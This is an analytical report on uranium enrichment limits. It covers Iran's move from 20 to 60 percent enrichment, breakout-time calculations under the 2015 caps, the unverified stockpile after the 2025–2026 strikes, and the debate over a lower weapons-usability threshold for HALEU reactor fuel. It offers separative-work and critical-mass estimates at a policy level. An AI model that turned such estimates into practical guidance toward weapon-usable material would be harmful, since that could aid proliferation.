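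The enrichment itself may also take longer than calculated. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* describes its estimates as theoretical minimums, reached only if every known operating centrifuge runs continuously at its proved or estimated capacity. Breakdowns or using only some of the machines would lengthen the time without changing the number of SWU needed.

Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies might also detect a state's effort to make a weapon. Goldston explicitly leaves the chance of detection out of his calculation, along with how far the state has already prepared the rest of the weapon. Detection matters most if it comes early enough for other governments to act, and a state that starts from 20 percent uranium can leave them much less time than one that starts from natural uranium.

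## Iran's enrichment and the limits set around it

Between 2010 and 2025, Iran enriched uranium to just under 20 percent and then to 60 percent, while IAEA inspectors recorded the amounts. Other governments soon found that the 20 percent line was little help in judging how quickly Iran could have material for a weapon. They tried limiting the size of Iran's uranium stock instead, and then tried limiting several things at once.

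### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

The Tehran Research Reactor is one of the small reactors that the United States exported in the 1960s. Iran uses the 5-megawatt reactor for training, research and irradiating targets, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It originally ran on weapon-grade fuel. The United States stopped supplying it after the 1979 revolution, and Argentina later converted it to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent and delivered a little over 100 kilograms of uranium in 1993. Iran's civilian reason for enriching to 20 percent therefore came from the same kind of conversion that Western governments were encouraging elsewhere.

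By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running low, and Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. The United States, Russia and France offered a swap. Iran would send abroad about 1,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, most of its stock, and get back fuel containing about 120 kilograms enriched to just under 20 percent. The two sides could not agree on when the uranium would leave, and on 9 February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20 percent itself, at Natanz. It later moved most of this work to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

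Over the next four years, Iran made 448 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at this level, according to the IAEA. Hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so this contained about 303 kilograms of uranium, of which about 60 kilograms was uranium-235. That is less than the 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in one significant quantity of LEU, but by Carlson's figures the uranium was enough feed to produce two significant quantities at weapon grade.

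Inspectors once found particles enriched to 27 percent at Fordow, which Iran attributed to a brief overshoot while it was starting up the centrifuges. Otherwise, Iran kept its enrichment below 20 percent throughout this period, but this did very little to ease concerns.

### The red line of 2012

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations General Assembly and drew a red line near the top. He wanted other countries to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent to make one weapon after further enrichment. From there, he argued, Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in a few months, possibly a few weeks. He put the line on enrichment because enrichment needs large plants that other countries can see.

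Netanyahu did not state his limit in kilograms, but analysts generally took it to be about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 160 kilograms of uranium. That is slightly more than the 138 kilograms Carlson says is needed as feed to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA, which classes the material as LEU, would count it as only about 0.4 of a significant quantity.

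The red line measured the remaining distance better than the 20 percent line did because it took account of quantity, but Iran could easily stay under it by turning hexafluoride gas into oxide for reactor fuel. Iran's total output passed 240 kilograms of hexafluoride early in 2013, but by then it was converting much of the gas, and the stock of gas peaked at 209 kilograms in January 2014. A plant can turn oxide back into gas, though this takes time and inspectors would probably notice.

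Meanwhile Iran increased its installed centrifuges by roughly half, to about 19,000. Netanyahu's limit didn't cover centrifuges. Each added machine shortened the time Iran would need to enrich further once it decided to, so the same 209 kilograms was more serious in 2014 than it would have been in 2012.

### The 2013 and 2015 agreements

In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim deal, which took effect in January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent. It diluted half of the uranium hexafluoride it had enriched to nearly 20 percent and converted the rest to oxide, and by July it had none of that gas left. In return it got limited sanctions relief.

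The full agreement came on 14 July 2015. The IAEA (2025) lists the parties as Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union's foreign policy chief. Iran accepted three main limits on enrichment:

- No uranium above 3.67 percent, for 15 years.
- No more than 300 kilograms of hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other forms, also for 15 years.
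- No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type and all at Natanz, for 10 years.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia in December 2015 to get under the second limit. It could still import fuel enriched to just under 20 percent for the Tehran reactor, and ready-made foreign fuel didn't count towards that limit.

The 300 kilograms of gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, which at 3.67 percent enrichment is a tenth of a significant quantity. The American negotiators used a different measure, breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon if it dropped the limits and went as fast as it could. They wanted a breakout time of at least a year, and estimated that it was two to three months before the agreement.

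### Why breakout time needs three caps

Breakout time is roughly the separative work still to do, divided by the work a country's centrifuges can do in a year. The remaining work depends on the size and enrichment of the country's uranium stock, and the annual capacity depends on the number and type of its centrifuges.

Holdren puts the capacity of Iran's oldest centrifuges at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each, so 5,060 of them could do about 4,050 to 5,060 SWU a year. Making a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,370 SWU. About 940 SWU of that work has already gone into the permitted stock, leaving about 4,430, or about a year's work for the centrifuges.

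The table shows how that year changes if one cap is lifted and the other two stay. The figures come from the separative work formulas, with tails at 0.3 percent throughout, and leave out the time needed to reconfigure a plant.

| Limits in force | Work remaining | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4,430 SWU | 10 to 13 months |
| No cap on stock (740 kg or more of uranium at 3.67 percent) | 1,920 SWU | 4½ to 6 months |
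| No cap on centrifuges (19,000 of the oldest type) | 4,430 SWU | about 3 months |
| No cap on enrichment (203 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent) | 520 SWU | 5 to 7 weeks |

Removing the cap on enrichment level would weaken the 2015 limits the most. A country that kept to the limits on stockpiles and centrifuges but enriched its uranium to 19.75 percent would still have only LEU, yet it could produce a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium within weeks.

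The cap had to limit the type of centrifuge as well as the number. Holdren estimates that the newest Iranian machines each produce 6 to 10 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would do as much enrichment work in five to nine weeks as the permitted machines do in a year.

### From 20 percent to 60

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. In December 2020, after the assassination of a senior nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, and Iran began enriching to that level at Fordow on 4 January 2021. An explosion damaged the Natanz plant that April, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent.

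The IAEA's quarterly reports show how the two stocks grew. The last column gives the 60 percent stock in significant quantities of HEU, each containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Date | Enriched up to 20 percent | Enriched up to 60 percent | Significant quantities at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 114 kg | 18 kg | 0.4 |
| November 2022 | 386 kg | 62 kg | 1.5 |
| November 2023 | 567 kg | 128 kg | 3.1 |
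| November 2024 | 839 kg | 182 kg | 4.4 |
| May 2025 | 275 kg | 409 kg | 9.8 |
| June 2025 | 184 kg | 441 kg | 10.6 |

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent shrank after November 2024 because Iran was using it as feed to produce 60 percent uranium. The 60 percent stock grew by almost half in the three months to 17 May 2025, according to an Associated Press report on IAEA figures (Fortune, 2025). Years of enrichment to 20 percent had left Iran with uranium that it could quickly enrich to 60 percent.

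Iran also had far more 5 percent uranium than the agreement allowed. Its total enriched stock on 13 June 2025 was 9,875 kilograms. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement by Britain, France and Germany, puts this at nearly 50 times the 2015 limit, which is correct if the limit is 203 kilograms of uranium. The 6,024 kilograms at up to 5 percent contained about 300 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 265 in the 60 percent stock. But the 5 percent stock was a much less urgent concern, because Holdren calculates that making a kilogram at 93 percent takes 58 SWU from uranium at 5 percent and only 5.3 SWU from uranium at 60 percent.

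Iran's enrichment capacity had grown too. Holdren gives estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year before the strikes of June 2025, at least 12 times what the agreement allowed. By his figures, enriching the entire 60 percent stock to 93 percent would need about 1,500 SWU, which Iran could in theory have produced in five to nine days.

### What the enrichment was for

Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich. The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and sets no ceiling on enrichment. According to L'Orient Today's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*, Iran's position is that it may enrich to any level it wants because its aims are peaceful. But the UN Security Council ordered Iran several times between 2006 and 2010 to suspend enrichment, and the obligation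 lapsed only with the 2015 agreement. The Council's six resolutions have applied again since 28 September 2025 (IAEA 2026).

Iran had a real civilian reason to enrich to 20 percent, at least at the start. The Tehran reactor needed the fuel, nobody had sold Iran any, and in 2012 Iran loaded the first fuel elements it had made itself. The amount Iran produced is harder to justify. Glaser's figures for a typical 30-megawatt reactor imply that a 5-megawatt reactor like Tehran's, used as heavily, would need about 23 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year. At that rate, the 303 kilograms Iran had made by early 2014 would last 13 years, and the 839 kilograms it held in November 2024 would last 36.

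Iran said it enriched uranium to 60 percent to make medical isotopes, and producers elsewhere did irradiate highly enriched targets for decades. Iran turned a small part of its 60 percent stock into targets in 2022, but the IAEA notes that the Tehran plant that separates isotopes from irradiated targets is not currently processing uranium ones. Isotope production doesn't explain a stock of 441 kilograms. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, finds "no credible civilian justification" for so much HEU, and no other state without nuclear weapons under the treaty has produced and accumulated uranium at 60 percent.

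It seems hard to dispute that Iran wanted at least the option of a weapon. AP (2025) reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. But in March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the programme suspended in 2003.

Holdren thinks Iran's enrichment programme most likely had several motives: a weapon option, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying fuel for the Bushehr power station, and a start on fuelling later reactors. Bargaining was probably another motive. Iran gave up its 20 percent uranium in return for sanctions relief in 2014, and it began enriching to 60 percent days after the explosion at Natanz, while negotiating to revive the agreement. Enriching further was a visible way to press for more concessions, partly because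 of the 20 percent line.

### The trouble with breakout time

Netanyahu told the US Congress in March 2015 that a breakout time of a year was too short, and that Israel's own estimate was shorter. He also objected that the limits would expire. President Obama partly conceded this a month later, saying that by year 13, 14 or 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges and a breakout time close to zero. Supporters of the agreement replied that without one, Iran would reach that point much sooner, as it did after 2018.

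Other critics thought breakout time encouraged people to worry about the wrong route to a weapon. The measure applies to a government that expels inspectors, or enriches in front of them, at plants that foreign air forces have already mapped. A government that wanted a weapon might prefer to build a secret plant, which analysts call "sneak-out". Iran had concealed both of its main enrichment sites until an exile group exposed Natanz in 2002 and the American, British and French leaders exposed Fordow in 2009. The 2015 agreement addressed this risk by letting inspectors track Iran's uranium from the mine and its centrifuges from the workshop. The breakout figure doesn't reflect those inspections, so people arguing publicly over whether it was one year or seven months overlooked what was arguably the more valuable half of the agreement.

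The one-year target is also hard to justify. Governments need time to detect a breakout, agree on what it means and act, but nobody showed that this takes twelve months rather than four. Breakout time also covers only the period until a country has enough material for one weapon, and its government might not think a single weapon worth the risk.

In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in about 12 days. Around the same time, inspectors reported finding uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, which Iran called accidental. Breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon, then stayed at a week or two for more than two years, but Iran did not produce that material. The figure was nearly useless for predicting what Iran would do, but it worked well for what negotiators had needed,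 which was to see how much of one limit they could trade for another.

### War and the missing stock

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States bombed them on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors.

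The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The other 8 kilograms, about a fifth of a significant quantity, is an estimate from operating records. Nobody outside Iran has checked any of the stockpile since.

Iran signed an inspection deal in Cairo in September 2025 but ended it on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution demanding information. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that they had been attacked illegally and that threats of further attacks made normal safeguards impracticable.

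The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks in Geneva that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended as an adviser. The war damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz, among other sites. Grossi said in March that his agency believed a significant amount of the 60 percent uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The article, which covers a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, also says the agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran has declared the plant but no inspector has ever seen it, a situation very close to what the critics of breakout time had in mind.

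Access has barely improved. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. At the meeting, the four Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched stock for a year and a half. The IAEA's older goal was to detect the loss of such material within one month. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

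So nobody can now make a confident public estimate of Iran's breakout time. The stock may be intact, buried or partly lost. Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA can't confirm this. It also can't count Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them.

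Bombing can destroy most of a country's enrichment capacity and still leave it with a breakout time well under the one year of 2015, because enriching uranium from 60 percent to 93 percent takes little additional work. Holdren calculates that if Iran could reach a quarter of its 60 percent stock and run 1 percent of its old centrifuges, it could have about 70 kilograms at 93 percent in four and a half months, which is more than two and a half significant quantities.

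### The limits under negotiation

The 2026 talks covered topics familiar from the 2015 negotiations. In early June they had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). Later that month the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end the war. According to US officials cited in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the deal called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium "at minimum". The two governments left the mechanism for further talks. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the two sides had no further contacts through mediators until September, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026).

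The effect of dilution depends on the final enrichment level. Mixing the 441 kilograms with natural uranium to reach 19.75 percent would produce about 1,370 kilograms of LEU. The IAEA's count would fall from 10.6 significant quantities to 3.6, and Iran would have no HEU from that stock. But by Carlson's figures, the diluted uranium would still be enough feed for almost ten significant quantities at weapon grade, and enriching it to that level would take only about 3,450 SWU. Diluting to 3.67 percent would add far more to the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade, but would leave Iran with about 8,800 kilograms, some 43 times the old cap. To restore anything like the 2015 limits, Iran would have to send most of the uranium abroad or dilute it almost to the level of natural uranium.

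The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. By 21 November the talks had stalled. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to negotiate about the 60 percent uranium as long as it stayed in the country, and thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider settlement. Inspectors would need to measure the uranium before and after any dilution inside Iran, probably starting in the Isfahan tunnels.

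## The dispute over reactor fuel just below 20 percent

Diluting Iran's 60 percent uranium to 19.75 percent would leave about 1,370 kilograms of material that legally counts as low-enriched. Companies in the United States and Europe are designing power reactors to run on uranium at or near that level, and a single core could hold more than that amount. In 2024 five specialists argued that such quantities could make a weapon without further enrichment, and that the 20 percent line is therefore too high for power-reactor fuel. The American Nuclear Society and others disagree, and much of the evidence that might settle the dispute is classified.

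### How a legal limit became a design target

Most advanced reactor designs would use HALEU, according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). Prasad names TerraPower, X-energy, BWX Technologies, Kairos and Oklo among the companies pursuing it, and attributes its popularity to how long a reactor can run before refuelling. Some designs require HALEU, and Cosgrove and Read (2024) identify them in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* as part of an argument against lowering the limit.

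| Type of reactor | Why it needs more uranium-235 | Effect they expect from a limit of 10 to 12 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Microreactors, about 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity | Many neutrons escape from a very small core | The smallest sizes become impossible |
| Reactors on TRISO fuel, tiny coated particles that withstand great heat | Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons in this form of fuel, and long, narrow cores lose others | Larger ones should still work below 10 percent, but smaller ones would not |
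| Fast reactors, which don't slow their neutrons down | A chain reaction with fast neutrons needs more concentrated fuel | Impossible on uranium; plutonium is the alternative |

Many reactor designs use 19.75 percent fuel. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), the five specialists, say that more uranium-235 almost always makes a designer's job easier, but governments discourage the use of HEU, so most designers stop just short of it. The gap between 19.75 and 20 percent presumably allows for small errors in manufacture and measurement. The journalist Kennedy Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that, according to Lyman, Oklo's 50-megawatt Aurora would use 19.75 percent fuel and TerraPower's 345-megawatt Natrium would average 18.5 percent.

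In 1954 Lawrence Hafstad settled on a limit of 20 percent partly because research reactors at the time could run on fuel enriched to that level without much loss of performance. Engineers now design reactors for 19.75 percent fuel because it is just under the limit. If the limit had been 25 percent, they would probably design many of these reactors for fuel just under 25.

This makes it hard to judge how much a lower limit would hurt reactor performance. A core optimised for 19.75 percent fuel will perform badly at 12 percent, but an engineer who started from 12 percent might have designed a different core. Fast reactors and the smallest microreactors do need HALEU. For many other designs, the popularity of 19.75 percent fuel is weak evidence that they need it.

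### From kilograms to tonnes

A typical research reactor of the 1950s held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. The US Departments of Energy and Defense are now funding more than ten designs whose cores would hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU, according to Kemp and colleagues.

A 5-tonne core at 19.75 percent, which is within that range, contains more than six bare critical masses. The IAEA would count it as about 13 significant quantities of LEU. By Carlson's figures, a state with centrifuges could enrich it into 36 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium. The reactor would also need replacement fuel, some of which might be stored on site or at a fuel factory.

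In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's lobbying organisation, urged the government to make more than 100 tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. That annual supply would fill more than 3,000 research-reactor cores of the old size. Congress then told the Department of Energy to share HALEU with private companies, and in October 2020 the department offered up to $4 billion towards two demonstration reactors that would each use several tonnes. Congress later provided $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies and another $2.72 billion for LEU production, including HALEU.

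Kemp and colleagues think regulators left HALEU lightly guarded because it was scarce. One research reactor didn't have enough for a practical weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who advised the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s also expected plutonium to fuel most future reactors. Some uranium enriched to 19 percent would have seemed a minor worry next to tonnes of plutonium, which is a much better weapon material. Plutonium never became the main reactor fuel, because uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap, but regulators kept the rules in place.

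### The case for a lower line

The five who reopened the question are unusually well placed to do so. Richard Garwin helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel has worked for decades on converting research reactors. R. Scott Kemp is a nuclear scientist at MIT, Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Mark Deinert is a nuclear engineer at the Colorado School of Mines.

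Their article in *Science* concludes that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon if there were enough of it. They estimate that a weapon using 19.75 percent uranium would need between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne. One power reactor could therefore hold enough for a weapon, which was never true of one small research reactor. They accept that such a weapon would be large and would present difficulties, but see no convincing reason why nobody could build it. They also argue that controlling the material has become more important because computing tools for weapon design have spread since the 1960s.

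Kemp and colleagues based this on unclassified data, and they describe what would follow if others confirm it. They asked Congress to have NNSA commission a new assessment from experts at the weapons laboratories. Because NNSA's parent, the Department of Energy, is spending billions to promote HALEU, they also wanted independent reviewers with security clearances to check the work and publish an unclassified summary.

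Pending the assessment, they proposed keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment, based on the information then available. If reactors use higher enrichments, they wrote, operators should guard large quantities of the fuel as strictly as HEU. Otherwise, they warned, many countries could legally acquire weapon-usable uranium and be "only days away from a bomb".

That last claim goes further than the rest of the article. The IAEA's conversion times for fresh HEU range from one to three weeks and assume that all necessary facilities already exist. To match those times with reactor fuel, a country would have to make extensive preparations in secret, and some fuels would take longer to process. A claim of "weeks, for a well-prepared government" would have been easier to defend.

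### What Carson Mark told Congress

Both sides of the dispute quote J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973 and so knew more about weapon design firsthand than almost anyone else free to discuss it. In 1984 he testified at a congressional hearing on converting research reactors to LEU. Kemp and colleagues write that he confirmed HALEU was usable in a weapon at enrichments as low as 10 percent.

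Cosgrove and Read quote more of Mark's testimony, which sounds less definite. He said it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion with uranium at 10 percent, but that "the penalties, however, are quite tremendous". He added that making a bomb was far harder than some people had claimed. He also supported considering 50 percent fuel for research reactors, though the proposal before the hearing was 20 percent.

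Mark's statement is good evidence that a weapon at 10 percent enrichment is physically possible, but it gives little reason to think anyone would choose to build one. Los Alamos took a similar position in 1954, when it told Hafstad that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any *practical* weapon. The two sides disagree about what is practical at 15 or 19.75 percent, and neither statement settles that.

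Mark also warned the committee against "blind black and white categorisation", because HEU covers a range of materials. Cosgrove and Read cite this warning against Kemp and colleagues, but it applies equally to anyone who treats 19.75 percent as safe just because it is below 20 percent.

### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter to *Science* that September. It wrote that research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert or misuse the fuel. It credited this record to IAEA inspections, material accounting and physical protection, which it said the article had not properly discussed. It also said that making an explosive from advanced reactor fuel would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel.

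The good safety record comes almost entirely from sites with too little HALEU to be worth stealing for a weapon. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this point in a reply in *Science* on 31 January 2025, quoted by Maize, where they argued that the present standards date from a time when HALEU existed only in small research quantities. Iran is a partial counterexample to that record. It did not divert imported fuel, but it justified enriching uranium to 20 percent by citing the needs of a research reactor, and later used much of the product as feed to produce 60 percent uranium.

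The letter's argument about who should set the limit is stronger. The IAEA and its member states established the present definitions, and a lower American limit would bind only the United States and its customers. Russia could keep selling reactors with 19.75 percent fuel, much as it became the alternative supplier of HEU when the United States tightened its export law. The American Nuclear Society warned that acting alone would make it harder for the United States and its allies to meet their shared nonproliferation goals.

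Kemp and his co-authors replied that international treaty makes each state responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the United States has often set a standard first and persuaded others later. The 20 percent line itself began that way. Their answer, however, works better for guarding than for classification, because the United States can decide by itself how many guards a HALEU store needs but not how often the IAEA inspects a HALEU reactor in another country.

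The society also accused Kemp and colleagues of calling uranium weapon-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass. This is unfair, because Kemp and colleagues put the minimum enrichment for a fast chain reaction at about 6 percent and the practical limit for a weapon at about 12 percent. A better criticism, which Cosgrove and Read share, is that they asked for a study but announced in advance that a "key outcome" should be a lower limit.

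### The price of a lower limit

Cosgrove and Read argue that the right limit depends on benefits as well as risks, and that Kemp and colleagues hardly considered the benefits. The *Science* article addresses them in one sentence, which predicts "only modest economic consequences" for many designs and cites the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors. According to Cosgrove and Read, the relevant analysis found that microreactors make more economic sense with fuel enriched to less than about 10 percent, because their owners gain little from a long-lasting core. That finding doesn't apply to other kinds of reactor.

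They are right that this is weak support for an industry-wide rule. But they don't give a cost estimate either, and by their own account, larger TRISO reactors can run on fuel enriched to less than 10 percent.

Their most interesting objection is that developers of fast reactors, if they could not use uranium above 12 percent, might return to plutonium, the fuel that engineers traditionally expected these reactors to use. Nobody disputes that plutonium is usable in weapons, and the IAEA's significant quantity for it is only 8 kilograms. A limit meant to reduce the risk from uranium could therefore lead to wider use of a more dangerous material. Research-reactor designers face a milder version of the same trade-off.

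Whether developers would switch to plutonium if HALEU were restricted depends on what plutonium fuel would cost. Operators would have to guard it under the strictest rules, and few countries can make it, so many developers might redesign their reactors or give up instead. The US government may soon make plutonium easier to get. In September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project objected, in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), to a plan to give private companies 19.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, nearly 2,500 significant quantities. If that material becomes reactor fuel, fast reactor developers will have a ready substitute for HALEU, which will strengthen the objection that restricting HALEU would push them to plutonium.

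But Cosgrove and Read mostly ignore the other half of Kemp and colleagues' proposal, which would let reactors use fuel above 12 percent under HEU-level security. A fast reactor could still run on 19.75 percent uranium, but its owner would have to pay for more guards and stronger barriers. Nobody in the exchange estimated that cost, which may be small for a large power station but ruinous for a microreactor meant to run almost unattended.

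Both sides also compare HALEU with plutonium from ordinary spent fuel, which the United States has used in a test explosion. Kemp and colleagues take the test as a sign that the technical problems of poor weapon material can be overcome. Cosgrove and Read reply that the world already tolerates the risk from this plutonium for the sake of nuclear power, so a much more speculative risk from HALEU should not automatically be unacceptable. They add that, as far as they know, no weapons laboratory has tested a HALEU weapon.

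### Who a lower line would stop

A limit of 10 or 12 percent would do little to slow a state with its own enrichment plant. Calculated with tails at 0.3 percent, uranium enriched to 10 percent has already received about 83 percent of the separative work needed to reach 93 percent. That share is about 85 percent for uranium at 12 percent enrichment and 90 percent for uranium at 20 percent. Lowering the line from 20 to 10 percent would raise the remaining work from about 20 to about 35 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran's centrifuges could have done that extra work in a few days.

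The lower line would matter much more for a holder who can't enrich uranium, because the bare critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls below 20 percent. Such holders include any thief and most potential buyers of exported reactors, since only a few countries can enrich uranium.

Guards help protect reactor fuel from thieves, but the relevant protection against a country that might seize the fuel in its own power station is inspection. The IAEA's older goal for fresh LEU fuel was to detect its removal within a year, and tighter American security rules would not change that goal. The IAEA could shorten the interval in its plan for a particular state without moving the 20 percent line. This may be the easiest way to address Kemp and colleagues' concern about exports while respecting the American Nuclear Society's insistence on international agreement.

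### Security rules already change at 10 percent

American and international rules on guarding uranium already draw a line at 10 percent. They put large amounts of HALEU above that line in a higher security category than less enriched fuel. Kemp and colleagues want to change the treatment of material above the line.

| Enrichment of a large stock | Present security category | Under the 2024 proposal |
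|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | III, the lowest | III |
| From 10 to 12 percent | II: detect theft early | II or I, depending on the exact line chosen |
| From 12 to just under 20 percent | II: detect theft early | I: prevent theft |
| 20 percent or more | I: prevent theft | I |

A 5-tonne core at 19.75 percent enrichment holds nearly a hundred times the minimum amount for the middle category, yet it stays in that category. Detecting a theft early is a reasonable aim when the thief would need several more thefts to have enough for a weapon. It is much less reassuring when one site holds several critical masses, even though a tonne of fuel would be hard to carry away.

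By 2023 the NRC was saying that HALEU might require extra security measures. In June 2026 it proposed some as part of a broad revision of its security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of that revision but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". It says that the NRC now accepts that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed, and that the proposal would require owners of the fuel to protect it more vigorously. The group is not a neutral judge of this idea, since Lyman works there and has promoted it, but it had no reason to flatter the NRC.

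The provision is unusual in a document that mainly loosens requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *modernizing security requirements* (2026) follows an order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens, and forecasts net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. It would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at a power reactor and let some owners rely on local police. The commission expects the new alternatives to suit mainly reactors not cooled by ordinary water, including many of the HALEU designs.

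The rules treat sabotage and theft separately, so this is less contradictory than it looks. A small reactor might release little radiation if attackers damaged it, and so need few guards against sabotage, but still contain enough HALEU to interest a thief. Under the proposal, an owner who showed that attackers could not cause a serious release would be exempt from most of the sabotage rules but would still have to follow the applicable rules on protecting the fuel. Much therefore depends on how strict the final theft rules are. The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026.

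### Contracts before answers

*NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, January 2025) said that the agency was completing plans to commission a report from the National Academies, the study that Kemp and colleagues wanted. Hruby noted that Kemp and colleagues had answered the American Nuclear Society in *Nuclear News* in November 2024, and that all sides recommended an evaluation by NNSA. Kemp welcomed the plan and asked the academies to cover every advanced fuel, as well as unconventional weapon concepts.

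Hruby left office that month when the administration changed. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* questioned whether her successor would be as interested, but expected the study to go ahead. The academies do not appear to have published the study by early December 2026.

Companies have signed contracts for HALEU without waiting for the dispute to be settled. In September 2026 the American enrichment company Centrus signed a multi-year contract to supply HALEU for several of Radiant's Kaleidos microreactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus to supply Radiant with microreactor fuel* (2026). Nine days later the same outlet reported a contract with another developer, Antares, in *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026). Antares will pay partly in advance, which will help Centrus expand its plant, and deliveries should begin by the end of the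 decade.

In November the European enrichment company Urenco agreed to enrich uranium for the Swedish developer Blykalla, which plans to build its first 55-megawatt lead-cooled reactor in the United States. Urenco expects to open the necessary plant at Capenhurst, England, in 2031. Patel (2026), in *Blykalla Secures World’s First HALEU Enrichment Contract for a Commercial Lead-Cooled Reactor*, reports that neither company disclosed the enrichment level, so outsiders can't tell whether the fuel would exceed a 12 percent limit.

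Much of the HALEU supply doesn't exist yet. *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Department of Energy had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity but had not documented any analysis of whether this would be enough. It also found that estimates of demand varied and that near-term supply might fall short. A shortage would delay the reactors, but it would also give regulators more time to decide on a limit before large stocks exist.

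Fuel for today's reactors is also becoming more enriched, though it would stay below any of the proposed lines. Framatome has signed the first contract to refuel an operating American reactor with uranium enriched above 5 percent, with delivery due in early 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (2026). In July 2026 the NRC permitted Framatome's factory to handle uranium enriched up to 10 percent.

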